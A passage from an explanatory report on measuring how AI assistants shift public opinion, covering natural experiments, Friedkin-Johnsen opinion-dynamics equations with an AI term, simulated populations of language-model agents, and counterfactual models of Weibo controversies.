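Comparisons with countries where access was limited can be useful for narrower questions. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, with Russian and Chinese counterparts whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), they estimated that activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to those sites and to mathematics forums. This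 kind of comparison suits programming better than politics because programming questions differ less between countries.

Companies release some AI features gradually. Google, for example, extended the AI summaries in its search results from the United States to other countries in stages. Such a rollout could support a study like the one of Fox News if pollsters were already asking the same questions in every country. But companies choose the order, often for reasons such as regulation or market size, which may be related to public opinion. There are also far fewer countries than there were towns with cable television. A company could give auditors much better evidence by releasing a feature region by region within a country, in random order.

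## Baselines computed from opinion-dynamics equations

An auditor cannot observe how opinions would have changed in the winter of 2022 without ChatGPT, but can simulate it using equations for how people influence one another. The auditor gives a simulated population its innate opinions, stubbornness and network of influence, then runs the equations once with a term for the AI and once without it. The run without the term is the counterfactual baseline, and the difference between the two runs is the population effect. Outside events such as heatwaves and elections cannot distort the comparison, because neither run includes them. The accuracy of the result depends on the equations and their inputs.

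Tsirtsis and colleagues provide a full example for AI that edits or explains people's posts. They measured how language models change posts, then used the Friedkin-Johnsen model to calculate how reading the changed posts would affect a population's opinions.

### How far an edit moves a post

Tsirtsis and colleagues built five classifiers for each topic to score posts from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Each classifier compares a post with typical texts from both sides and outputs a confidence that the post is in favour. The score is a weighted average of the five outputs. On tweets by people whose stance was known, the score matched that stance about 87% of the time. The researchers requested five edits of every post with each of three prompts, such as "Improve the following post", and estimated the average change in score.

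A confidence score is not quite a measure of how strong an opinion is. In one tweet, someone asks Hillary Clinton to stop emailing them but says they are still voting for her. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B made the tweet livelier while keeping both points, and the score rose from 0.72 to 0.98. Few readers would think the writer's support had grown that much. The direction of the measured bias is more trustworthy than its size. When the researchers told Gemma 3 12B to hold conservative or liberal views, its bias shifted in the expected direction.

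Some edits reversed a post's stance. One model turned a sarcastic tweet about cracking ice, with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax, into an earnest warning about the Arctic. The table shows the percentage of posts whose stance reversed, according to the classifiers, for Gemma and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Topic | Gemma: against → in favour | Gemma: in favour → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna: in favour → against |
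|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8 | 0.4 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 0.6 |
| Abortion | 16.6 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 0.9 |
| Atheism | 1.3 | 19.3 | 3.6 | 1.5 |

Tsirtsis and colleagues left these reversals out of their main estimates because a user would probably not publish a post that contradicts their own view. Including the reversals did not change the overall pattern. No human users took part in the experiment, so it is unknown how many people would notice a reversal.

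Models from different companies had largely similar biases, so a platform that swapped one for another might change little. A model's bias as an editor correlated only moderately with the opinion it gave when asked directly (r = 0.41). Models that spoke favourably of atheism usually made posts more hostile to it, so an auditor who relied only on an opinion questionnaire would have got the direction of that bias wrong.

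### The instruction behind Grok's slant on abortion

An AI can also change how readers understand a post without editing it. X's "Explain this post" feature uses the company's Grok model to add context in three bullet points. Tsirtsis and colleagues took 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts from 2016 that were still online and ran each through Grok five times, using X's published instructions. GPT-5.4 then classified the resulting 1,170 claims.

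Grok supported the post in 35% of its claims about pro-choice posts and opposed it in 10%. For pro-life posts, most claims were supportive and only 4% were opposed. After allowing for repeated claims about the same post, Grok was an estimated 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (95% interval 9 to 38).

X's instructions contain four guidelines on content, and the researchers removed them one at a time. Only the guideline to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" made a significant difference to the bias. Adding it to the other three raised the support gap by 20 points (11 to 28). Without it, the remaining bias was not statistically significant.

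This version comparison is unusually informative because it identifies a sentence that X could delete. But it covers only one topic and 78 old posts, and it measures what Grok wrote rather than what readers came to believe, which has to be calculated from the equations.

### The AI term and the gap between two equilibria

In the ordinary Friedkin-Johnsen model, people respond to their neighbours' opinions. Tsirtsis and colleagues have them respond to the AI's version of those opinions instead:

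xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ · xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) · Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · f(xⱼ(t))

Here f turns the opinion someone holds into the opinion others perceive. Its simplest form is

f(x) = m·x + (1 − m)·v

where v is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it leaves unchanged, and m is the weight that the original opinion keeps, between 0 and 1. If m is 0.9 and v is 0.8, a post with an opinion of 0.5 reads as 0.53 and one of 0.9 reads as 0.89. The effect is the same as giving everyone an extra, invisible neighbour who always holds opinion v.

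Setting f(x) = x removes the AI and gives a no-technology baseline, at least for editing tools. In the second run, an auditor could instead use a rival model's f for a replacement baseline, or the f of the same product with one instruction deleted for a version comparison.

With the linear f, both runs settle down, and the difference between their final opinions has an exact formula:

x_AI − x* = (1 − m) · (I − mC)⁻¹ · (I − Λ) · [v·1 − W·x*], where C = (I − Λ)W

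The symbols x_AI and x* stand for the lists of everyone's final opinions with and without the AI. W is the table of who listens to whom, Λ is a table with each person's stubbornness on its diagonal, I is the identity matrix (the matrix version of the number 1), and **1** is a list of ones. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- W·x* is the average opinion each person hears from neighbours in the baseline, so the square bracket is the distance from there to the AI's neutral point.
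- (I − Λ) scales that distance by each person's openness to influence, 1 − λᵢ.
- (I − mC)⁻¹ equals I + mC + (mC)² + …, which adds the effects that arrive through friends, friends of friends and so on.
- (1 − m) is the strength of the AI's pull.

Without AI, Ana, Ben and Chloe from the opening section's example settled at about 46, 65 and 77 on their scale from 0 to 100. To apply the formula, suppose an AI with m = 0.9 and a neutral point of 80 now edits everything they write to one another.

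| Person | Stubbornness | Average opinion heard in the baseline | Distance to 80 | Direct pull | Final shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 | 71.2 | 8.8 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 69.2 | 10.8 | 0.86 | 1.30 |
| Chloe | 0.8 | 65.4 | 14.6 | 0.29 | 0.53 |

Chloe hears opinions furthest from the AI's neutral point but moves least because she is stubborn. Ana's shift is nearly twice the AI's direct pull on her because Ben and Chloe have moved too. The average shift is 0.89 points.

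### When a small bias grows

Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the final shift with what they call the one-off bias, the average amount by which the AI would change people's innate opinions if it edited each of them once and nobody influenced anybody. With x̄₀ as the average innate opinion, the one-off bias is

B = (1 − m)(v − x̄₀)

The comparison becomes simple if everyone has the same stubbornness λ and influence is balanced, meaning that each person receives as much attention in total as they give. Averaging over neighbours then leaves the population's average unchanged, so without AI the average stays at x̄₀. With AI, let the average settle at x̄₀ + S. Averaging the updating rule over everyone gives

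S = (1 − λ)(m·S + B)

because social influence passes on a fraction m of the existing shift and the AI adds B. Solving for S gives

S = B × (1 − λ) ÷ [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

The expression multiplying B is the amplification factor. With invented values of m = 0.9, v = 0.8 and an average innate opinion of 0.5, the one-off bias is 0.03.

| Stubbornness | Amplification factor | Shift in average opinion |
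|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.74 | 0.142 |
| 0.3 | 1.89 | 0.057 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.019 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.003 |

An auditor who sets stubbornness to 0.3 when it is actually 0.6 gets an estimate of the opinion shift that is three times too large. If the limit is 0.05, that error alone would make a passing system fail. With the other parameters at these values, the network amplifies the AI's bias if stubbornness is below about 0.47 and dampens the bias if stubbornness is higher. As stubbornness approaches zero, the whole population ends up at the AI's neutral point, even if the AI edits very lightly.

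The average stubbornness is not enough to predict the shift. Ana, Ben and Chloe have an average stubbornness of 0.5, for which the formula predicts a shift of 2.7 points on their scale, three times the true figure of 0.89. The formula overestimates the shift because their influence on one another isn't balanced. The others listen to Chloe, whose innate opinion is 80, and would have moved about halfway to the AI's neutral point without the AI.

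### Eighty thousand Twitter users

Because real networks are also unbalanced and real edits do not follow a straight line, Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on part of Twitter's follower network, using a curve for f that they fitted to Gemma's actual edits. The network had 81,306 users and about 1.8 million connections. They invented the users' characteristics. In the main runs, 40% of users leaned in favour and 60% against, with average stubbornness of 0.3. They picked a share of users at random to be "AI adopters", whose every post went through Gemma.

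The simulated population started out opposed to abortion and stayed opposed if nobody used AI. As the share of adopters rose from zero to 60%, average opinion moved steadily towards support. On other topics, larger biases in Gemma's edits moved average opinion further in the direction of the bias. Runs on Facebook and Google Plus networks gave similar results.

The researchers then varied stubbornness and the initial balance of opinion. Across many combinations, the largest shift on abortion was 8.9 times the one-off bias, and typical ratios were lower. In the worked example with m = 0.9, a ratio of 8.9 would require a stubbornness of about 0.01, although the simulations don't follow that formula exactly because of the fitted curve and the uneven network. The shift was largest where the two sides were almost equal in number and the AI favoured the smaller one.

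Average opinion settled in all these runs, but some individuals on the Twitter and Google Plus networks kept changing their opinions indefinitely. An auditor who applied a limit to the average could therefore get a stable figure, but a measure of how far each individual moved might depend on when the simulation stopped.

In a further set of runs, people became less stubborn as their neighbours' opinions moved away from their own innate opinion, and used AI less as they became more opinionated. Average opinion moved further in the AI's direction when opinionated people cut their AI use more sharply, and when disagreement weakened stubbornness less. Both findings are odd, because more AI use and less stubbornness each increased the shift in the main simulations. They differ possibly because the published results for these runs give average opinion without subtracting a run with no AI for each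 setting. Changing how stubbornness works also changes the no-AI baseline, so some of the movement may not be due to AI.

### Adding a term for private conversations

These equations describe AI that sits between people. Somebody who asks ChatGPT about a carbon tax is not reading a neighbour's post, so the model needs another term. One option, offered here as an illustration, is to give the assistant a share cᵢ of the attention that person i pays to others:

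xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ · xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) · [(1 − cᵢ) · Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · xⱼ(t) + cᵢ · aᵢ(t)]

Here aᵢ(t) is the opinion that the assistant's answers convey to person i. Non-users have cᵢ = 0, so the assistant influences them only through other people. If everyone gives the assistant the same share c and it always conveys opinion v, the equation is identical to the editing model with 1 − m = c. A chatbot that gets a tenth of everyone's attention would then produce the same 0.057 shift as the editor in the worked example.

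The result depends heavily on whether the assistant's opinion can change. *The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (2025) adds a media source to the network and compares two cases. If the source's opinion is fixed, then in some networks where everyone has the same number of connections, total opinion rises by at least an amount proportional to how far the source's opinion exceeds the average. If the source updates its opinion as everyone else does, total opinion rises by at most (1 + γ)/n of its original value, where n is the population and γ is the fraction by which the source's opinion exceeds the average. For a source 20% above the average in a population of a million, the rise is at most about one part in a million.

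A deployed chatbot is closer to the stubborn source, since an argument with one user does not change what it tells the next one. But it may also adapt its answers to the user. Two people with innate opinions of 20 and 80 and stubbornness of 0.3, who listen only to each other, settle 10.6 points apart. If each gives a fifth of the attention they gave each other to an assistant that repeats their own current opinion back to them, they settle 12.7 points apart. Their average is 50 either way, so a limit on average opinion would not detect the change.

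Conversations may also alter the parameters. In an experiment with 83 people, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* found that a chatbot that always opposed participants' arguments shifted their opinions more, while one that always backed them made them more agreeable in later conversations with other people. Greater agreeableness might change how much those people influence others or are influenced by them. A model that treats the assistant as one more source of influence and holds λ and W fixed would omit any such change.

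### What human experiments say about the updating rule

The evidence for the Friedkin-Johnsen model comes mainly from groups far smaller than a country. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) describes it as experimentally validated for small and medium-sized groups, which is more validation than most models of opinion formation have. *Cascade-driven opinion dynamics on social networks* (2025) adds that the validation took place offline, where people deliberate directly. Online, opinions spread through posts and reshared news, on different timescales.

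In one of the larger laboratory studies, *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power*, Friedkin, Jia and Bullo (2016) followed 30 small groups through 15 issues each. Each issue was a dilemma about how confident one should be before taking a risky option with a high payoff. People who had swayed their group more on earlier issues were more stubborn, or less open to influence, on later ones. A person's stubbornness score from a discussion of immigration may therefore be wrong for a discussion of a carbon tax.

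*Conformity to popular, not average, opinions* (Denton, Feldman and Johannemann, 2026) challenges averaging models with one in which people tend to adopt an opinion from a cluster of similar ones. If five people estimate a quantity at 0 and five at 100, an averaging model moves an observer towards 50, an answer nobody gave. The data came from earlier experiments in which participants estimated the correlation in a scatter plot, saw up to three other people's estimates and could then revise their own. On nearly 10,000 revisions set aside for testing, the conformity model fitted better than averaging in all five experimental conditions, though one alternative measure of fit gave less clear results.

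The averaging model in that comparison was the older French-DeGroot model, which doesn't give people a permanent innate opinion. The difference hardly matters for a single revision, because both models predict a weighted average of a person's first answer and other people's answers. Over many rounds, the choice of rule can change the baseline. When Denton and colleagues simulated 100 people with no outside influence, average opinion often moved well away from the middle under the conformity model, and faster than under averaging. An auditor who assumed averaging could mistake that drift for the effect of an assistant.

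The same data give a rough estimate of stubbornness. In the averaging models, people gave their own answer between 2.8 and 14.8 times the weight of another person's, depending on the condition. For someone who sees three other answers, that is 48% to 83% of the total weight in one round of averaging. Using 48% and 83% as λ in the worked example gives shifts of 0.029 and 0.006 respectively, a nearly fivefold difference, with no amplification in either case. These estimates come from judgments about scatter plots, and political views may be harder or easier to move. Still, they are all higher than the value of 0.3 assumed in the main Twitter simulations.

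### Where the other numbers would come from

The auditor also needs a weight for every connection. According to *Randomized opinion dynamics over networks* (2018), Friedkin and Johnsen measured influence in their experiments by asking participants to distribute chips among the people they had talked to. No one could do this for 1.8 million Twitter connections. The auditor could instead record opinions repeatedly and find the weights that best reproduce them, but losing one person's data can mean starting again. A list of followers shows who might see a post but not how much weight they give it. *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks* (2026) still leaves estimating both openness and influence weights from real opinion data to future work.

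Polls make the fitting harder because they often record only "for" or "against". *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations* (Xing, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to check whether a proposed set of stubbornness values and initial opinions could have produced a sequence of such answers. Passing the check shows that the values are possible, but other values might pass too.

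Innate opinions are uncertain too. *Robust Opinion Maximization* (Theologis, Terzi and colleagues, 2026) calls it highly unrealistic to assume that researchers know the model's parameters precisely, since they estimate innate opinions from surveys, past data or proxies. In the model, the final average is a sum of everyone's innate opinions, weighted by each person's influence. Chloe's weight is 0.65 and Ben's is 0.12, so if a survey overstates Chloe's innate opinion by 10 points, the baseline average will be 6.5 points too high. The same error in Ben's would make it 1.2 points too high.

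Much of this error cancels if the auditor subtracts one simulated run from another. Lowering Chloe's innate opinion from 80 to 70 reduces the average by 6.5 points without AI and by 5.9 points with it, so the estimated effect changes by only 0.6 points. If the auditor instead subtracts the simulated baseline from a real poll, the estimate is wrong by the full 6.5 points. The equations are therefore better for estimating an AI's effect than for predicting what a country would have thought without it. Even the difference between runs can be badly wrong if the stubbornness values are wrong.

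### If innate opinions move

Friedkin-Johnsen equations hold innate opinions fixed, which limits how far the AI can pull anyone. But people who have supported a carbon tax for two years may come to regard this position as their own view. A simple way to represent this change is to run the model in rounds, with the final opinions of one round becoming the innate opinions of the next.

In the balanced example, with m = 0.9 and v = 0.8, the average starts at 0.5. If stubbornness is 0.3, the average shifts by 0.057 after one round and by a total of 0.195 after five. If stubbornness is 0.6, it shifts by 0.019 after one round and 0.083 after five. In both cases the average eventually reaches 0.8, so stubbornness determines only how long that takes. The auditor would have to decide how many months one round represents, because the equations don't define it.

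Small changes to what happens between rounds of discussion can also shift the baseline substantially. *Intransigence or compromise* (Wang, Swartling Sennhed and colleagues, 2026) models negotiators who vote after each round. Anyone too far from the median keeps the same position in the next round, and everyone else compromises. In the paper's example, one person starts at 1 and four start at 0, with equal influence and a stubbornness of 0.1 for those who compromise. With no AI present in either case, the group agrees on 0.20 without the voting rule and on about 0.71 with it, because the person who started at 1 holds that position while the others move closer.

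*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* points out that innate opinions may come from the media. An assistant could shape them in the same way. If an auditor surveys people two years after the launch and enters their answers as innate opinions, the baseline will already include some of the assistant's influence. The survey therefore has to take place before the launch, and any later change to the baseline's innate opinions has to be based on an assumption about how people would have changed without the assistant.

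## Baselines from simulated populations of language-model agents

Opinion-dynamics equations reduce an argument to a number, so they cannot show why one answer about a carbon tax persuades people and another does not. A newer kind of simulation represents each person with an agent, a language model instructed to act as one member of the population. The agents read what others write and revise their own written opinions. The auditor compares a population that has the assistant with one that does not, and can put the deployed assistant itself into the simulation instead of an equation for its average effect.

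### How a run works

In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, Nasim and Fay (2026) built a simulated population of language-model agents to study rival campaigns about disputed claims.

1. Each of 30 agents receives a persona, a short description that gives an age band, an occupation, a location, a news habit and a writing style. It contains nothing about the person's opinions.
2. The program links the agents in a network. Each agent reads the posts of four others, chosen at random.
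3. The researchers assign each agent a starting attitude, such as scepticism about the claim, and the agent puts it into words. In a pilot where agents chose their own attitudes, every persona hedged and every opinion scored as exactly neutral.
4. In each round, every agent sees its current opinion, the opinions of the four agents it follows and any campaign message addressed to it. It then writes a new opinion of up to 80 tokens, or about 60 words. Its starting opinion also counts, with a weight of 0.3, much like stubbornness in the equations. Campaigns run for 25 rounds, and eight quiet rounds follow.
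5. After the run, a separate language model reads every opinion and scores its stance from −1 (rejects the claim) to +1 (accepts it). The agents never see these scores, so the measurement cannot influence the discussion.

A second, larger scoring model largely agreed with the first (r = 0.93), but Nasim and Fay did not check either against human readers.

### Matched runs

For the baseline, Nasim and Fay reran the simulation with the same network, personas and starting attitudes but no campaign. The campaign's effect is the difference in average stance between the two runs. The two populations are identical at the start, whereas a historical study has to use a neighbouring country that resembles the one with the assistant.

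The runs in a pair still differ by chance, because language models generate text partly at random. One different sentence in the second round changes what its readers write in the third. A single pair could show an effect where none exists, so Nasim and Fay averaged 16 pairs for each campaign condition on each claim.

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared matched pairs of runs, each with 10,000 simulated civilians. The active run in each pair added 1,000 accounts working for an influence campaign. Lift is a difference-in-differences measure, calculated as the change in the active run minus the change in the baseline run, with the sign reversed if the campaign aims to lower the opinion. Across 13 pairs, the lift on a scale from 0 to 10 was 0.13 for trust in Russia, 0.13 for support for eating insects and 0.34 for a campaign against trust in public institutions. All three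 were statistically significant, but this shows only that the pairs gave consistent results. Civilians in the same run influence one another, so the sample size is 13 rather than 130,000. The size of the lift also depends on the researchers' own formula for how far each post moves a reader.

### Opinions that moved with no campaign

Nasim and Fay chose eight claims, ranging from clearly false to well supported. The default stance in the table is the position that the population's underlying model tends to take on each claim.

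| Claim | Default stance | Drift with no campaign |
|---|---|---|
| The MMR vaccine causes autism | −0.99 | −0.15 |
| 5G networks harm human health | −0.85 | Towards rejection |
| Approved GM foods pose distinctive health risks | −0.75 | Towards rejection |
| Remote work reduces productivity | −0.37 | Slightly towards rejection |
| Social media is a principal cause of the rise in adolescent mental-health problems | −0.16 | Slightly towards rejection |
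| Economic growth can be fully decoupled from carbon emissions | −0.05 | Slightly towards rejection |
| Nuclear power is the safest large-scale source of electricity | +0.20 | Towards acceptance |
| Vaccination has substantially reduced childhood mortality | +0.89 | +0.15 |

Every population started with the same mix of attitudes, so the drift must come from the claim and the model. Nasim and Fay say that the direction of the drift follows the evidence for the claim. The direction also matches the sign of the model's default stance in all eight cases, including the three contested claims, which the evidence does not settle. An auditor simulating opinion on a carbon tax could see the same drift toward the model's default stance.

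On the MMR claim, drift accounted for about two fifths of the raw change in average stance when both campaigns were active. That implies a raw change of about −0.37, of which about −0.22 remains after subtracting the matched run. An auditor who compared only the start and end of the campaign run would have attributed the whole raw change to the campaigns.

The remaining −0.22 does not measure a contest between two sides either, because the model that wrote the campaign messages refused to argue that the vaccine causes autism, and 97% of the messages from the supposed supporters of that claim argued the opposite. On childhood vaccination, the campaign meant to dispute the benefits raised acceptance by 0.21 relative to the matched run, partly because 58% of its messages defended vaccination. Comparison with a matched run measures the effect of the influence actually simulated, which may differ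 from the one intended, so the auditor also has to read the messages.

Opinions also converged within untouched populations, which lost between 29% and 45% of their variance. The size of this loss was almost unrelated to how far the average drifted. Campaigns reduced the variance further on every claim. If a constraint limits changes in the spread of opinion, the auditor needs a matched run for the spread as well as the average. Otherwise, an assistant would appear to have caused convergence that was happening without it.

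### A population without AI that is made of AI

Removing the assistant from the simulation still leaves a public made up entirely of language models. If these agents and the assistant come from the same company, or were trained on similar text, they may lean the same way on the carbon tax. The simulated public would then share some of the assistant's views before interacting with it.

Much recent text, like the biomedical abstracts that Kobak and colleagues studied, includes language-model output, so a model trained on it may reproduce opinions that assistants have already influenced. A model whose training ended before ChatGPT's release would avoid this problem, but it would lack information about later events, which the no-technology baseline is supposed to include.

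Subtracting a matched run removes only some of these biases. In an invented example, real people would average 50 out of 100 on the carbon tax without the assistant and 54 with it. The agents start with a bias towards the tax.

| Population | Without the assistant | With the assistant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 50 | 54 | 4 |
| Agents 10 points too favourable, with a normal response | 60 | 64 | 4 |
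| Agents 10 points too favourable who respond twice as strongly | 60 | 68 | 8 |
| Agents 10 points too favourable, where the assistant closes a fifth of the gap to its own position of 70 | 60 | 62 | 2 |
| Agents 48 points too favourable, with a normal response | 98 | 100 | 2 |

If the bias only adds 10 points to the agents' opinions in both runs, it cancels and the difference between the runs is correct. If the agents are also more persuadable than people, the difference overstates the assistant's effect. The shared bias can also make the difference too small. If an assistant moves opinions a fifth of the way towards 70, real people who start at 50 move 4 points, but agents who start at 60 move only 2. Agents near the top of the scale have no room to rise by 4 points. An auditor who saw only the simulated runs could not tell which of these cases applied.

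In a published simulation by Nasim and Fay, the effect of the campaign against the claim about growth and emissions shrank from 0.087 to 0.032 when agents were sorted into two communities by opinion. One community already agreed with the campaign, so its opinions had little room to move further, and the campaign barely shifted the other community.

Researchers who use matched runs often avoid claiming that their results hold for real populations. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) describes its aim as an "internal causal contrast within a synthetic system". *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), which simulates generative AI's influence on group opinion, presents its findings as hypotheses to test with people. Nasim and Fay limit their conclusions to artificial populations.

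### Changing the model changes the effect

If the agents' biases shifted both runs equally, every model would give the same estimate of an influence. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) provides a way to check this. In its experiments, populations of ten agents discussed subsidies for electric vehicles for 20 rounds, with a different model for each population. In a control condition, the agents answered the same survey each round but never wrote or read statements. The influence is therefore discussion, and the outcome is the standard deviation of opinions on a scale from −1 to +1, which started at 0.47 in every population.

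| Model | Final spread without discussion | Final spread with discussion | Effect of discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 | −0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.28 | 0.12 | −0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.14 | 0.16 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.27 | 0.36 | +0.09 |

(The no-discussion figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 are derived from the other two columns.) Without discussion, the GPT-4.1 agents grew further apart, while the Claude Opus 5 agents came close to agreement. The models' results still differed after subtracting the control. Discussion reduced disagreement among GPT-4.1 agents and increased it among Claude Sonnet 5 agents, so the models' biases must interact with the influence of discussion. Each condition had only three to five runs, but the models ranked similarly when the topic changed to a four-day working week.

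Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, found an equally sharp contrast between two small models. Their 100 agents debated whether a ship remains the same ship after every part has been replaced, a puzzle with no obvious political slant. At the start, half strongly agreed and half strongly disagreed. Agents running on Meta's Llama drifted towards agreement unless they talked only to agents who shared their view, while agents running on Google's Gemma stayed evenly split on every network. Even when only 10% of Llama agents agreed at the start, agreement became the most common position if the network connected only agents with opposing views. Gemma agents began to change their opinions once the researchers told them how opinion was divided among their neighbours.

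With some models, a group of agents can move outside the range of opinions it started with, which never happens in averaging equations. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) traces this to anchors, positions that agents from certain model families move towards regardless of the opinion researchers assign them. An auditor who tried only one model could mistake its anchor for the public's natural opinion.

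### A few sentences in a persona

The wording of personas can change the baseline as much as the choice of model. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) built agents from respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. They placed 500 agents on a simulated platform like Twitter, where agents could share posts and follow one another. The most detailed personas listed the agent's demographics, ideology, interests, party identification and 2020 vote, along with the parties and public figures it loved or hated.

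With those personas, almost no agent followed anyone from the other party. The researchers then removed the statements about love and hate, party and vote, one type at a time, without changing the platform. Cross-party following rose towards the rates on the real Twitter, where 33% of liberals and 20% of conservatives followed people on the other side in one study of users who follow politicians. Removing the same statements from the agents' public profiles made little difference, so the segregation came from the agents' private instructions.

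No version of the personas was accurate on every measure. Full personas exaggerated the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party by 15 points on a 100-point scale. Deleting the love and hate statements corrected this but left the network segregated. When Democratic agents followed Republicans at a realistic rate, the warmth gap had fallen below the survey's figure. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that a survey records what people think about each topic but not how much they care, while a language model treats each answer as an instruction to act on.

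An auditor who used full personas would get a baseline with hardly any contact between parties. The matched comparison could then miss an assistant that drove the parties apart, because they would already be almost completely separated. Michailidis and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the exact persona text, test the effect of removing each part, try several models and compare the result with more than one real-world benchmark.

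### How closely agents match people

The most direct test is to give people and agents the same discussion. For *DEBATE* (2025), Chuang, Tu and colleagues recruited 2,832 Americans and gave each group of four one of 107 topics. They kept 697 groups (2,788 people) after discarding those with incomplete or off-topic answers. Each participant reported a private opinion on a six-point scale, wrote posts, chatted with the other three in turn and then reported a final private opinion. They created a "digital twin" of each person by giving a language model the person's demographics, initial opinion and first post.

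The human groups hardly converged. The standard deviation of their private opinions fell by 0.10 on average, compared with 0.34 among twins running on Llama 3.1 8B. People tended to move towards their partner's view, and the twins did so too strongly. This suggests the loss of diversity in Nasim and Fay's untouched populations may partly reflect how language models behave in groups. If agents respond too readily to one another, a simulation could also exaggerate how far an assistant's influence spreads from users to non-users.

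Chuang and colleagues corrected much of the problem by fine-tuning the model on the human conversations. In the fine-tuned model's simulations, private spread fell by 0.06, which was closer to the human fall of 0.10 but now slightly too small. Fine-tuning also helped two other models, and the improvement carried over to groups and topics not seen in training. The models still predicted individual people's changes of mind imperfectly, and they did worse when the twins responded to one another's messages instead of real human ones.

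In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) examined a single step of opinion change. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, before and after reading three Reddit comments on each topic. They then had six models simulate each person's final answer. When given people's real initial opinions, five of the six models showed no statistically significant bias in either direction. This is among the best evidence for such simulations, because a population average can be accurate despite large errors about individuals if those errors cancel out.

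The result is weaker for an audit of one topic, because some errors cancelled only when Pohl and colleagues combined the three topics. For example, people who saw a statement in favour of a basic income lowered their support by 0.43 points on a five-point scale, and those who saw the opposite statement lowered it by 0.36. For Gemini 3 Flash, the falls were 0.54 and 0.05. Even a bias too small to be significant may matter. GPT-5.2's overall bias of 0.07 points equals nearly two points on a scale from 0 to 100, which would exceed a one-point limit unless the matched run cancelled it.

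All six models failed when they had to guess people's initial opinions from demographics and personality. They produced too few extreme views, and their later answers were also biased. This supports starting the simulation from a survey of real opinions taken before the launch. But after the first round, agents respond to simulated opinions, and a two-year baseline would involve many rounds. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift", in which small errors accumulate until the simulated population no longer resembles the human one.

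Agents have also done well on longer histories. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* reports that OpinioNet (Liu et al., 2026), whose agents represent ideological communities, beat the Friedkin-Johnsen model and two other equation models on real social-media data. Such tests are not routine. According to *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics* (2026), neither of two earlier platforms for simulating social networks had its opinion trajectories checked against real ones.

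A model that matches the opinions of a country with the assistant could still be wrong about the same country without it, so reproducing history does not guarantee a good counterfactual baseline. An auditor could test how the agents respond to persuasion by simulating a trial with a known result, such as the large British persuasion experiments, and checking whether they respond as strongly as the participants did. That would test the effect on people who are directly exposed. The spread of influence through a population would need a separate check, for instance against a trial that assigned whole communities to treatment or control.

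### Learning the baseline from real events

Another approach replaces the artificial public with records of a real one. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Public Opinion Projection for Intervention Decision-Making*, wanted to predict how a controversy on the Chinese platform Weibo would have developed if the authorities had acted differently. Their starting point is a simple equation for the fall in attention to an event:

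fall in attention = α·b + β·a

Here b is the event's baseline, its tendency to fade without help; α is the rate at which it fades; a is 1 if officials made an announcement and 0 if not; and β is the effect of the announcement.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that attention to an event falls by 50 points after an official announcement but would have fallen by 40 without it. The announcement's true effect is 10 points. If attention to events with no announcement falls by 20 points on average, a direct comparison with those events gives an effect of 30. That estimate is too high because officials often speak when attention is near its peak. The counterfactual method avoids this error by comparing the same event with and without the announcement.

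Finding the 40 with the equation requires knowing the 10 first. The full method instead estimates an event's state from its first 12 hours. Ren and colleagues collected 539 events, 120 of which included an official announcement, a rumour rebuttal, guidance through the media or action against accounts. They turned the posts into hourly measures of attention, sentiment and polarisation (the variance of sentiment). They used a neural network to estimate which posts had triggered which others.

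A second network compressed each event's early history into a summary of its state. Its training penalised summaries that revealed whether anyone had intervened, to make events with and without an intervention more comparable. The program then projected the next 24 hours from that summary. To estimate an effect, it ran the projection from the same summary with the real intervention and with none, and took the difference.

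| Intervention | Events | Change in total attention (95% interval) | Change in polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media guidance | 29 | −0.47 (−0.71 to −0.21) | −0.008 |
| Action against accounts | 8 | −0.52 (−0.92 to −0.05) | −0.014 |
| Official announcement | 34 | +0.53 (−0.21 to 1.32) | +0.034 |
| Rumour rebuttal | 11 | +1.04 (0.53 to 1.51) | +0.002 |

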